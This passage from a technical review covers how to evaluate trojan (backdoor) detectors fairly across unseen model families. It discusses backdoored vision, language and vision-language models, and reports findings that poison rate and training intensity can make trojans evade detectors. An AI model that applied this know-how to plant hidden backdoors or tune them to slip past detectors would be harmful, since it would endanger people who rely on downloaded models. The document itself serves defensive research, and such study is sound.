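Balancing the families doesn't remove differences in how the clean and trojaned models were trained. Large models usually start from a public base model. If the clean examples are official releases, only the trojaned models have had extra fine-tuning, and a detector that recognises fine-tuning of any kind would get a perfect AUC.

Ge, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *EntropyScan*. Their detector is for vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. It measures how a model spreads its attention over a picture in the first layer of its language component, and compares the result with the official base model. Fine-tuning on harmless data could plausibly change this spread too, so they trained 96 trojaned models and 96 clean ones. Each clean model had the same settings as a trojaned counterpart and differed only in its training data. All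 the models used the same batch size and number of passes through the data.

At a fixed threshold, the detector caught about 97% of the trojaned models and flagged none of the 96 clean ones. That is good evidence that it doesn't simply detect fine-tuning. But its false positive rate may not be zero. If the rate were 3%, the detector would still flag none of 96 clean models about one time in twenty.

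The comparison between models in the same experiment is much less informative. Ge and colleagues used the ShadowCast and ImgTrojan attacks only on LLaVA-1.5, and the VL-Trojan attack only on Otter. The average AUC was 0.89 for ShadowCast, 0.99 for ImgTrojan and 1.00 for VL-Trojan. Trojans might be easier to detect in Otter, or VL-Trojan might be easier to detect in any model. The second explanation seems more likely, because an older method that Ge and colleagues adapted for comparison also caught every VL-Trojan model but hardly any of the ShadowCast ones.

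VL-Trojan was planted in versions of Otter with four different image-processing networks. This is the right design for comparing architectures, but the attack was so easy to detect that the AUC was 1.00 for all four, so the results can't show whether trojans are harder to detect in one architecture than in another.

A stricter control would be to train the clean model on the same triggered examples as its trojaned counterpart, but with correct labels. Only the trojaned model would then learn to associate the trigger with the attacker's target. This would rule out detectors that respond to any unusual pattern in the training data, harmful or not.

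### Training intensity

Trojans in two model families can differ in how hard they are to detect, even when the triggers and poison rates are the same. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) studied how this difficulty depends on training intensity, their term for how thoroughly a model fits the poisoned data. Training intensity depends mainly on the poison rate, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data (epochs). The researchers trained trojaned versions of a single language model, RoBERTa, at three intensities.

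| Training | Poison rate | Learning rate | Stopping point | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | Attack success of 70% | 92–95% | 74–91% |
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | Attack success of 70% | 92–95% | 75–98% |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | 200 epochs | 91–95% | 75–100% |

The experiments covered two classification tasks, three kinds of trigger (a rare word, a sentence and an unusual sentence structure) and three detectors, for 18 combinations. Two of the detectors used trigger inversion, and the third was a random forest trained on weight statistics. In 12 of the 18 combinations, both conservative and aggressive training made trojans harder to detect than moderate training did. In the most extreme case, the weight detector's success rate on a hate-speech task fell from 100% to 0%. Clean accuracy hardly changed, so a tester who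 recorded only clean accuracy would have missed the difference.

Yan and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for each effect. Conservative training stops as soon as the attack works well enough, so even the true trigger produces the target label with less confidence. An inversion detector may therefore find the trigger but not flag it as a trojan. Aggressive training makes the model respond to the exact trigger but not to similar inputs, so a gradient search has little to guide it towards the trigger. Aggressive training also moves the weights much further from those of a clean model, outside the range the weight detector was trained on.

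Their figures are detection rates on trojaned models only, so they can't show whether recalibration would have helped. They also cover only one language model, so they can't show how much the effect varies between families. But detection rates changed dramatically even though the architecture stayed the same. If the same learning rate and number of epochs amounted to conservative training for one family and moderate training for another, the resulting drop in detection would look just like failed transfer.

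Ge and colleagues also found that detection depends on how well the trojan works. In their ShadowCast models, a poison rate of 0.14% gave an attack success rate of 16% and a detection AUC of 0.77. At 0.86%, the attack worked 73% of the time and the AUC was 0.88. At 5.71%, it worked about 95% of the time and the AUC was 1.00. They trained on only four datasets at each rate, so the figures are rough, but the trend is clear. If trojans worked 16% of the time in one model family and 95% in another, a detector like theirs could show an AUC gap of 0.23 between the families for that reason alone.

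This would be hard to correct for afterward, because the two experiments had conflicting results. Ge and colleagues found that stronger trojans were easier to detect, while Yan and colleagues found that aggressive training usually raised the attack success rate and often made detection harder.

So the tester should match intensity while building the models. One reasonable approach is to fix the trigger, target and poison rate, then train each trojaned model until it reaches a set attack success rate. A clean model has no such rate to reach, so it should train for as many epochs as its trojaned counterpart. Attack success doesn't fully measure intensity, however. For the sentence-structure trigger on film reviews, it averaged 75% under all three kinds of training. The tester should therefore also record the number of epochs and the average loss on triggered inputs, which shows how confidently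 the model produces the target label. With enough computing time, it would be better still to build each family's models at two or three intensities and compare families at each one.

The number of training epochs seems to affect detection in TrojAI's models too. In the February 2021 image round, Reese and colleagues estimated that it shifted detection accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points on average, and that models which trained quickly were harder to classify. They say they can't draw firm conclusions because the organisers hadn't controlled the number of epochs. In an object-detection round two years later, however, models that trained for longer were harder to classify.

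### Cost and coverage

No test set can cover more than a tiny fraction of possible models. For the February 2021 image round, Reese and colleagues counted about 900 million possible combinations of the settings they considered relevant and controllable. They had about 300 models to analyse, or 0.00003% of the total. Even a simple image classifier took 5 to 10 hours to train on an A100, a data-centre GPU. Training all 900 million would take at least 4.5 billion GPU hours, about half a million years on one GPU.

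A useful comparison of a few families is feasible, by contrast. Four families with 64 clean and 64 trojaned test models each, plus the same number of tuning models, come to 1,024 models. The 64 trojaned models in each family could be 16 attacks with four random seeds each. Building all the models would take 5,000 to 10,000 GPU hours, or roughly four to eight weeks on eight GPUs. The tester should also allow for models that never make it into the test. TrojAI left 28,235 models out of its datasets, more than it used in them, because some weren't accurate enough and others were surplus.

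Large language models are far more expensive to build, so their test sets are small. TrojAI's April 2024 round had 12 training models and 12 test models. If half the test models had trojans, the AUC of a detector that guesses at random would have a standard error of about 0.17. A test this small could reveal a complete failure but not a moderate transfer gap.

With so few models, the tester has to choose which factors to vary. The factors named in the claim take priority, so a test of unseen families should use most of its models to cover different families. Factors known to affect detection, such as trigger type and training intensity, should take the same few values in every family. The tester can hold the other factors fixed, but this narrows the claim. If every trigger is a small patch, for example, the results don't show whether the detector would transfer when the trigger is a photo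 filter.

The apparent effect of an uncontrolled factor may be misleading. The February 2021 round did not control the amount of simulated fog and rain in the training pictures, and detectors seemed to struggle more with models trained on pictures with little of either. Reese and colleagues warned that the data were too unbalanced to trust this result. In the September 2022 round, which did control the weather, detectors did slightly worse with more fog and rain. The detectors and architectures had also changed, so the later result doesn't prove the earlier one wrong. Still, a developer who had acted on the earlier result could have spent months on the wrong problem.

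## Tuning, running and scoring detectors on equal terms

Even a well-built test set can give an unfair comparison if only one detector's developer had models from the test family to tune on. For example, if one developer tunes detector X on family A and another tunes detector Y on family B, a comparison on either family can favor the detector that was tuned on it.

| Detector | Tuned on | AUC on A | AUC on B |
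|---|---|---|---|
| X | A | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Y | B | 0.60 | 0.93 |

Detector X, tuned on family A, leads by 0.35 there, and detector Y, tuned on family B, leads by 0.31 there, so the choice of test family decides which one wins. If the tester retunes X on family B, it scores 0.92 there and Y's lead shrinks to 0.01, so the other 0.30 was X's transfer gap. There is also no sign that Y transfers better, since each detector scores about 0.6 on the family it was not tuned on.

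Developers can easily make this comparison by accident. They build some models, tune a new detector on part of the collection and test it on the rest. Then they run an older detector with its published settings, which its makers chose on other families. Both scores are correct, but the difference between them is weak evidence of which method is better.

Yang and colleagues tuned MNTD and their own detector, ArcGen, on several sets of traffic-sign architectures, and always compared the two on the same set. On MobileNetV2, ArcGen scored 0.76 and MNTD scored 0.55 when the set left out that architecture, while ArcGen scored 0.99 and MNTD scored 0.80 when the set included it. ArcGen scored about 0.2 higher in both fair comparisons. But MNTD tuned with MobileNetV2 scored higher than ArcGen tuned without it, 0.80 to 0.76. A reader who took one score from each of two papers could easily end up with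 that pair and choose the worse detector.

### Three conditions for every detector

The tester can avoid this by running every detector under the same three conditions.

| Condition | What the developer gets from the new family | What may change |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | Nothing |
| Recalibrated | Clean models | The threshold |
| Fully retuned | Labelled clean and trojaned models | Everything, within a fixed budget |

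The frozen condition shows what happens when someone downloads a detector and runs it on a new family. The developer fixes the settings and the threshold beforehand, and the tester changes neither.

In the recalibrated condition, the tester scores some clean models from the new family and resets the threshold to give the intended false positive rate. This condition uses only clean models because real users can get them much more easily than trojaned ones. The tester needs a fair number of them. With 19, a threshold at the highest clean score gives a false positive rate of 5% on average, but the true rate will exceed 10% about one time in seven. With 99 and a threshold at the fifth-highest score, the average is still 5%, but the true rate will exceed 10% only about one time in forty. The models used to set the threshold can't also serve as test models. They should have the same kind of training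 history as the clean test models, because a threshold set on official releases may be wrong for models with further fine-tuning.

The fully retuned condition measures how well the method works after proper tuning on the family. It requires a detector that other people can retune, which research code often doesn't allow. Reese and colleagues report that TrojAI, for its official results, accepted only detectors with a standard interface for retraining on a new collection of similar models.

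Comparing the conditions helps diagnose a failure. If the error rates are bad when the detector is frozen but good after recalibration, the failure was in the threshold. If only retuning helps, the detector ranked the new family's models poorly until it was retuned on them. If retuning doesn't help either, the family is hard for that method, or the budget was too small. Recalibration can't change the AUC within a family, so the tester needs to report only two AUCs for each family (frozen and retuned) but three pairs of error rates (frozen, recalibrated and retuned).

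An equal budget means the same labelled models and the same number of settings to try. The tuning set should also stay the same size. If the frozen detector was tuned on 384 models from three families and the retuned one on those plus 128 from a fourth, some of the improvement may come from the extra models rather than the new family. Retuning on 96 models from each of the four families would keep the total at 384 and avoid this.

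Equal computing time is harder to arrange, and may matter less for detectors that learn from labelled models. Yang and colleagues trained ArcGen for about 3.5 hours and MNTD for about half an hour. Training time alone probably doesn't explain ArcGen's lead, because ULPs trained for 5.8 hours and had the lowest overall score on the same task. Building the 1,536 tuning models took 48 hours on eight GPUs, far longer than training any of the three detectors, so giving every detector the same models equalises most of the computing time. Trigger-inversion detectors instead use most of their computing time when scanning a model, so the tester should set a time limit per scan and report the time each detector used.

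Human effort is even harder to equalise. Mazeika and colleagues barred contestants from training extra trojaned networks, because this would have favoured teams with more computing power. Three standard detectors they ran as baselines had AUCs between 0.63 and 0.74, far below the winner's near-perfect score. But most of the winning teams used different methods for different architectures and data sources, and nobody knows how well the baselines would have done if someone had adapted them to each architecture as carefully.

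### Choosing settings without the target family

A developer can tune a detector on the held-out family even if none of that family's models are in the tuning set, for example by trying three designs on the family and keeping the one that works.

Choosing settings by their score on the held-out family can inflate that score considerably. Suppose a developer tries 20 groups of settings, each with a true AUC of 0.70 on that family. With 64 clean and 64 trojaned test models, each measured AUC has a standard error of about 0.05. If the errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score 0.79 on average. In practice the inflation would be smaller, because all the settings are scored on the same test models and their errors are therefore correlated.

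Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, studied the same problem in image classifiers. In domain generalisation, a classifier trained on several kinds of data, called domains, must work on a new one. For example, it might learn from photographs and have to classify cartoons. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine training methods on seven datasets, trying 20 randomly chosen combinations of settings for each method and test domain.

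Their results on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which the link between colour and label changes between domains, show how much scores depend on the way settings are chosen. One of the nine methods, invariant risk minimization, tries to find features that predict the label in the same way in every domain. When the researchers chose settings using only the training domains, it scored 51.8% and ordinary training on the pooled data scored 52.0%. When they chose settings on the test domain, the scores were 70.2% and 58.5%. Invariant risk minimization therefore led by nearly 12 points only when they chose settings on the test domain. If they had done this for invariant risk minimization alone, an even less fair comparison, its lead would have been 18 points.

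Across all seven datasets, choosing settings on the test domain raised average accuracy by only about 2 points, so Colored MNIST is an extreme case. But no method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average when settings were chosen the same way for both, so giving just one method that 2-point advantage could make it look best when it isn't.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe two legitimate ways to choose settings, and both work for trojan detectors. The first is to set aside some models from every tuning family and choose the settings that give the detector its best score on those models. This is simple, but it can favour settings that rely on signs of a trojan found only in those families.

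The other is to leave out one tuning family at a time. With tuning families A, B and C, the developer tunes on A and B and scores on C, then does the same with each of the other two pairs. The developer then retunes on all three families, using the settings with the best average score. This method did worse than the simpler one in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's experiments, although it imitates the real task more closely and so ought to choose better settings. For ordinary training, its average accuracy was 63.8%, compared with 67.0% for the simpler method. Colored MNIST accounts for about four-fifths of that difference, so the result may not carry over to trojan detectors. Leaving out a family also means tuning on fewer families, which is a serious loss when there are only three.

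*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) uses a third approach, reserving one whole domain for choosing settings. A developer with five tuning families could tune on four and use the fifth only to choose settings, but the chosen settings would then depend heavily on which family is reserved.

The fully retuned condition allows the developer to choose settings on the target family, but the final score must come from different models. *WOODS* (2022), a set of time-series benchmarks, describes a procedure in which the tester splits the test domain in two, chooses settings on one part and reports the score on the other. Each training run is allowed one query to the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also limited queries, to 20 per method, and evaluated only the final version from each training run, because choosing the best moment to stop would have required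 many more queries. They still didn't consider this a valid benchmark for unseen domains, and recommended that researchers label such results clearly.

Using several held-out families gives some protection if information does leak. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) measures the leak as the difference in test accuracy between choosing settings on the test domains and choosing them in the ordinary way. The leak shrank as the number of test domains grew, presumably because settings that happen to suit several domains at once are harder to find.

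The simplest safeguard is for the developer to record the settings and threshold before anyone runs the detector on the held-out family, and for the tester to run it once. If a bug requires a second run, the report should mention it. TrojAI teams could submit a new detector roughly every 12 hours, so the organisers kept an extra set of hidden models to check whether anyone was overfitting to the main test set. Those models came from the same process as the test models, so the organisers could use them to detect overfitting to particular models but not to their families.

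### Software faults that look like failed transfer

A detector can score badly on a new model family because of a bug in the code around it. Before a full run, the tester should convert to the new format one trojaned and one clean model that the detector already classifies correctly. The converted models should give nearly the same outputs as the originals on the same inputs, and the trigger should still work on the trojaned one. If both checks pass but a black-box detector's score changes noticeably, its code is probably at fault, because its queries should be getting nearly the same answers as before. A weight detector's score may change without a bug, for example because an export tool folded a normalisation layer into the neighbouring layer.

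A model can't be converted into a different architecture, so for each new architecture the tester should train one model with an easy trojan, such as a large patch that works almost every time, and then apply the trigger using the detector's own code for loading models and preparing inputs. If the trigger doesn't work when run through that code, the detector has little chance of finding the trojan.

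| Fault | Possible effect | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't load | No score, or a default score | Count the models loaded in each family |
| Wrong preprocessing | The model gets distorted inputs, and the trigger may fail | Measure clean accuracy and attack success through the detector's own code |
| Wrong chat template | A language model behaves differently, and the trigger may fail | Compare the exact tokens with those used in training |
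| Raw outputs (logits) read as probabilities, or the reverse | Features fall outside the expected range or bunch together | Check whether the outputs are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 |
| Mismatched layer names | The detector skips layers or reads the wrong ones | List every weight array the detector reads, with its shape |
| Changed numerical precision | Small differences in weights disappear | Score the same model at both precisions |
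| Crashes scored as 0.5 | The AUC mixes real scores with made-up ones | Count crashes by family and by label |

A failure to load a model is usually obvious, as when a change in PyTorch stopped older TrojAI detectors from reading newer models. With other faults, the detector may still produce plausible scores. If an image model expects pixel values between 0 and 1 but the detector sends values from 0 to 255, the model still returns an answer. Measuring clean accuracy through the detector's code would reveal the problem, because the result would be far below the accuracy recorded when the model was built.

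Chat templates cause a similar problem for language models. A template is the fixed text and markers that surround each message in a conversation, and it differs between model families. If the attacker planted the trojan using one template and the detector sends plain text, the trigger may work less often or not at all. The tester should compare the tokens the detector sends with those used to plant the trojan, since a missing marker or an extra space is easy to overlook.

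Logits are a classifier's raw class scores, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. A detector that applies softmax to outputs that are already probabilities will flatten them. In a ten-class model, a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.23 if the other nine classes share the remaining 0.01 equally. The order of the classes doesn't change, so accuracy stays the same and won't reveal the error, but a detector that relies on unusually confident answers loses most of its signal.

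Mismatched layer names are a risk for weight detectors. Some loading code skips any array it can't match and leaves random or zero values in its place. A detector that reads the weight file directly may also find only half the layers it expects. In that case the model itself works normally, so measuring its accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem. Checking the list of arrays and their shapes is better.

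Lower precision can erase the evidence that a weight detector needs. A common 16-bit format, bfloat16, stores numbers between 0.5 and 1 in steps of about 0.004. If fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.500 to 0.501, conversion would round it back to 0.500. Enough rounding of this kind could also weaken the trojan, so the tester should measure the attack success rate again after conversion. If users will download the models at the lower precision, testing at that precision isn't a fault, and the claim about the detector should state it.

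A detector's AUC can fall sharply when the testing code records crashes as scores of 0.5. Suppose clean models score between 0.6 and 0.7 and trojaned ones between 0.8 and 0.9, which gives an AUC of 1. If the detector crashes on 40% of each group, the AUC falls to 0.68, because every trojaned model that crashes ranks below every clean model that doesn't. If the clean scores were all below 0.5 and the trojaned scores all above it, the same crashes would lower the AUC only to 0.92. Crashes can even raise the AUC if they happen mostly on clean models that would otherwise have scored high.

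The tester should therefore report the crash rate separately and compare detectors on the models that all of them could score. Both numbers are necessary because leaving out crashed models can also make a detector that crashes on difficult models look better than it is. One TrojAI analysis team tracked the share of scores that were below 0, above 1 or not numbers. This check is useful but can't detect a crash recorded as 0.5, which looks like a valid score.

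TrojAI also had a separate server, with a short time limit, where teams could run their detectors on a few public models before the official test. Its only purpose was to expose differences between a team's computers and the official ones. A tester comparing detectors across families could do the same with two or three models per family, as long as those models aren't in the final test.

### Scoring each family separately

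In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, families A and B each had an AUC of 0.92, but their pooled AUC was 0.87. Dividing the trojaned-clean pairs by family shows how the higher scores in B lower the pooled AUC.

| Trojaned model | Clean model | Share of pairs | Chance that the trojaned model scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 25% | 0.92 |
| B | B | 25% | 0.92 |
| B | A | 25% | 0.99 |
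| A | B | 25% | 0.64 |
| All pairs | | 100% | 0.87 |

Half of these pairs compare models from different families. With six families of equal size, the share rises to five-sixths, so the pooled AUC depends mostly on how scores compare across families.

In Yang and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10 models with a common patch attack, ArcGen's AUCs for the six architectures average 0.88, but a column headed "All" gives 0.80. The paper doesn't define that column. If it is a pooled AUC, shifts in the scores between architectures could explain the difference. MNTD averages 0.63 on the same models and has 0.61 in the "All" column, so ArcGen's lead is smaller in that column than in the average.

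The tester should compute the AUC within each family, then report the average and the lowest. An average of 0.83 could come from three families that all score about 0.83, or from two that score 0.99 and one that scores 0.50. Reporting the lowest distinguishes these cases, which matters to a user scanning models from the third family. The pooled AUC is still worth reporting for users who must apply one threshold to a mixture of families, provided the test set has a similar mixture.

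AUC doesn't measure how well the detector performs at the threshold people will actually use, so the results for each family should also include the true and false positive rates at that threshold. The developer picks a target false positive rate, such as 5%, and sets the threshold to achieve it on the tuning families. The tester applies the same threshold to the new family and reports both rates. If the scores shift upward, as in family B of the earlier example, both rates rise, so the true positive rate alone would suggest that the detector transfers extremely well.

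For the same reason, true positive rates at frozen thresholds aren't a fair way to compare two detectors. One may catch more trojaned models simply because its scores have drifted upwards. The recalibrated condition brings both detectors to roughly the same false positive rate on the new family, so its true positive rates are better for comparing them. The frozen rates show what a user would get without recalibrating.

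### Uncertainty from models, tuning and families

Every score needs an estimate of its uncertainty. For the AUC, Hanley and McNeil published a convenient formula in 1982. If *A* is the measured AUC, *n*₁ the number of trojaned models and *n*₀ the number of clean ones, the standard error is the square root of

[*A*(1 − *A*) + (*n*₁ − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*n*₀ − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²)] / (*n*₁*n*₀),

where *Q*₁ = *A*/(2 − *A*) and *Q*₂ = 2*A*²/(1 + *A*). *Q*₁ approximates the chance that two random trojaned models both score higher than one clean model, and *Q*₂ the chance that one trojaned model scores higher than two clean ones.

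For an AUC of 0.80 from 64 clean and 64 trojaned models, *Q*₁ is 0.667, *Q*₂ is 0.711 and the standard error is about 0.04, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.72 to 0.88. With 16 models of each kind, the standard error would be 0.08, and with 256 of each, it would be 0.02.

Error rates are just as uncertain. If a detector catches 41 of 64 trojaned models, its true positive rate is 64%, give or take 12 percentage points. If it flags 3 of 64 clean models, its true false positive rate could be anywhere from 1% to 13%. Testing on 64 clean models can't confirm a false positive rate below 1%, because a detector that flags none of them could still have a true rate above 4%.

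When two detectors score the same models, they are often wrong about the same ones, so comparing their separate confidence intervals can miss a real difference between them. It is better to bootstrap the difference directly. The tester draws a new set of models at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and computes the difference between the two detectors' AUCs on it. After doing this a few thousand times, the tester takes the middle 95% of the differences as a confidence interval.

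The draws should follow how the tester built the models. If the 64 trojaned models come from 16 attacks with four random seeds each, the four models with the same attack probably get similar scores. Drawing single models would treat them as independent and make the interval too narrow, so it is safer to draw whole attacks, with all four models each time.

None of this accounts for luck in the tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that one method may beat another only because its random search for settings happened to go well. They repeated their whole study three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits, training 45,900 networks in total. Some results varied a great deal. When they chose settings by leaving out one domain at a time, one method scored 29.0% on Colored MNIST with a standard error of 7.7 points, compared with 1.2 for ordinary training. Retuning a trojan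 detector three to five times on the same labelled models takes much less computation, because the tester doesn't have to build the models again.

Testing more models per family makes each family's score more precise but provides no information about other families. Suppose a detector has AUCs of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.60 on three unseen families, averaging 0.75, with hundreds of test models in each. If those three were a random sample of families, the usual 95% interval for the average over all families would run from 0.42 to beyond 1, too wide to be useful. The families tested are rarely a random sample, since testers tend to pick popular architectures that are easy to train.

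The same limit applies when comparing detectors. If two detectors were equally good across families in general, one of them would win on all three test families a quarter of the time by chance. With six families, one would win on all of them only about 3% of the time. Once each family has enough models for a reasonably precise score, a tester with spare computing time will usually learn more about transfer by adding another family than by adding more models to the existing ones.

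## Results on image classifiers with unseen architectures

### Early claims, 2019 to 2020

Early papers on learned queries focused more on new triggers than on new architectures. In *Universal Litmus Patterns* (ULPs), Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019) wanted their queries to work on any architecture, so they randomly switched off parts of the tuning models (dropout) while learning the queries. But in their experiments on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10), all the models had a similar design based on VGG networks. They tuned on ten trigger patterns and tested on ten others. ULPs reached an AUC close to 1 on both datasets, which is good evidence about new triggers but little about new architectures.

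*Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* tested MNTD on six unseen architectures in its dog-and-cat experiment, where the AUC averaged 0.85. This doesn't measure a transfer gap, because the experiment had no version of MNTD tuned on the target architecture. MNTD averaged more than 0.97 on other tasks where the architecture was known, but the difference between the two results isn't a transfer gap either. The tasks were different, and MNTD had 4,096 shadow models of one architecture for those tasks, compared with a few dozen of each architecture in the dog-and-cat experiment.

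The same paper tested new triggers and new data more thoroughly. On five trigger shapes much larger than any in the tuning set, MNTD had an AUC of at least 0.97 on digits and 0.89 to 0.98 on CIFAR-10. When the shadow models were trained on a different photo dataset, MNTD's AUC on CIFAR-10 patch trojans fell from 0.92 to 0.83.

*Odyssey* claimed that its own detector worked across architectures. The detector looks for a single small change to the pixels that makes a model misclassify many different pictures, and flags the model if the change works more than half the time. Edraki and colleagues had found that trojans tend to make such a change easier to find. On CIFAR-10 models of four architectures, the detector was 98.7% accurate, compared with 92.5% for a white-box version of MNTD, 64.2% for MNTD in its usual black-box form, and 68.6% for ULPs.

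Edraki and colleagues blamed the poor result from ULPs on the variety of architectures. ULPs' 96.5% accuracy on a Tiny-ImageNet collection with only one architecture supports this, but the two collections also differed in their images, triggers and the attackers' choice of labels. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, the trained detectors learned from 80% of the pooled models and were scored on the rest. Both parts presumably included all four architectures, so the comparison tested the detectors on mixed families rather than unseen ones.

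### The ArcGen experiment

Yang and colleagues ran the largest test on unseen architectures in 2025, when they introduced ArcGen, a learned-query detector trained to ignore the architecture of the models it examines. They used 16,896 models across four datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB (German traffic signs) and ten classes from ImageNet.

For the three smaller datasets, Yang and colleagues tuned on a simple convolutional network, SENet18 and ResNet18, with 256 clean and 256 trojaned models of each. The unseen architectures were MobileNetV2, ShuffleNetV2 and EfficientNetB0. On ImageNet the simple network was too inaccurate to be useful, so they tuned on ResNet18, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0, with 64 clean and 64 trojaned models of each. They tested on SENet18, ShuffleNetV2 and three vision transformers.

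The main test attacks were BadNets, which stamps a patch on a picture, and Blended, which mixes a faint pattern into the whole picture. For tuning, Yang and colleagues planted trojans with random patterns, sizes and transparency. The attacker trained on 55% of each dataset's training pictures and the defender on the other 45%. Each score is the average of five runs.

These are the AUCs for traffic-sign models with BadNets trojans. The seen and unseen labels don't apply to MM-BD, the margin test, because it doesn't learn from any model family.

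| Detector | Simple network (seen) | SENet18 (seen) | ResNet18 (seen) | MobileNetV2 (unseen) | ShuffleNetV2 (unseen) | EfficientNetB0 (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNTD | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| ULPs | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| ArcGen | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| MM-BD | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.49 |

MNTD went from useful to nearly random on the unseen architectures. ArcGen did far better on MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2, but it scored too low on EfficientNetB0 to be of much use for scanning models.

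The other datasets give a more varied picture. The next table averages the AUCs over architectures and over both attacks.

| Dataset | MNTD, seen | MNTD, unseen | ULPs, seen | ULPs, unseen | ArcGen, seen | ArcGen, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| MNIST | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
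| ImageNet | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

ArcGen scored higher than both of the other learned-query detectors on every unseen architecture, with every dataset and both attacks. That makes 28 comparisons with each detector, so its lead is very unlikely to be due to a lucky choice of test models.

Only part of ArcGen's lead over MNTD comes from better transfer. On CIFAR-10, ArcGen beat MNTD by 0.31 on unseen architectures, but it also beat it by 0.23 on seen ones, so most of its advantage there comes from being a better detector in general. On traffic signs, it led by only 0.07 on seen architectures and by 0.24 on unseen ones, so better transfer probably accounts for most of its lead on the unseen ones.

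Yang and colleagues' headline claim is an improvement of "up to 42.5%" on unseen architectures. This matches one result, for Blended trojans in MobileNetV2 traffic-sign models, where ArcGen scored 0.9705 and MNTD 0.5455. The figure is a difference in percentage points of AUC, and it's the largest lead over MNTD on any unseen architecture. The average lead was 0.23 on the three smaller datasets and 0.10 on ImageNet. (Four of the leads over ULPs were larger than 0.425. The largest was 0.61, for BadNets trojans in ShuffleNetV2 models on ImageNet, where ULPs scored only 0.33.)

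### ImageNet and vision transformers

MNTD performed almost as well on unseen ImageNet architectures as on seen ones. With Blended trojans, it scored slightly higher on the unseen architectures (0.78) than on the seen ones (0.75).

| Architecture | MNTD, BadNets | ArcGen, BadNets | MNTD, Blended | ArcGen, Blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SENet18 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
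| ViT-B/16 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| ViT-L/32 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.95 |

Both detectors found Blended trojans more easily in the vision transformers than in SENet18, even though the transformers have the least in common with the convolutional networks in the tuning set. SENet18 is a ResNet18 with extra units that reweight its channels.

The most likely explanation is the training pipeline. Yang and colleagues started the transformers from pre-trained weights, and the clean ones were about 96% accurate, compared with 78% to 90% for the convolutional networks. A more accurate model may respond more consistently to the queries, which would make a trojan's effect stand out. Because the pipeline changed along with the architecture, these scores don't show that transfer to transformers is easy in general. The three transformers also belong to one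 family, so testing on them is closer to one test of transfer than to three.

The result agrees fairly well with the older dog-and-cat experiment, which also used ImageNet photographs and few classes. MNTD performed no better than chance on traffic signs and CIFAR-10, but this doesn't show that learned queries fail in general.

### Separating difficulty from failed transfer

The average scores for seen and unseen architectures can't be used to measure the transfer gap, because they come from different architectures. For traffic signs, Yang and colleagues also tuned each detector on eight combinations of architectures. One combination had four architectures, and four others each left out one of them. We can therefore compare the score for each of the four when it was in the tuning set with its score when it was the only one left out.

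| Architecture | MNTD, left out | MNTD, included | Gap | ArcGen, left out | ArcGen, included | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| SENet18 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.10 |
| ResNet18 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.07 |

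MNTD's transfer gap on MobileNetV2 was 0.30, which confirms that MNTD can find trojans in that architecture after being tuned on it. The gaps are calculated from the unrounded scores.

MNTD also scored 0.86 to 0.88 on MobileNetV2 with the three-architecture tuning sets that included it, so the gap is about the same when the number of architectures is held constant. Holding that number constant matters because the four-architecture set was presumably a third larger, and the extra models alone could have helped.

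SENet18 and ResNet18 had the smallest gaps for MNTD, probably because their designs are similar and each was in the tuning set when the other was left out. The two would usually count as one family, so leaving out only one of them doesn't test a detector on an unseen family.

The MobileNetV2 result looks different for ULPs. They scored 0.55 on MobileNetV2 when tuned without it and 0.63 when tuned with it. The gap is only 0.08 because they did badly either way.

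This comparison isn't possible for EfficientNetB0 or ShuffleNetV2, because neither was in any of the eight traffic-sign tuning sets. EfficientNetB0's low score in the main results could be because trojans in it are hard to detect, because the detector failed to transfer, or both. Scores on both architectures changed a great deal depending on which other architectures were in the tuning set, which is a useful clue to the cause.

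| Tuned on | MNTD on ShuffleNetV2 | ArcGen on ShuffleNetV2 | MNTD on EfficientNetB0 | ArcGen on EfficientNetB0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, SENet18, ResNet18 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| The same three and MobileNetV2 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
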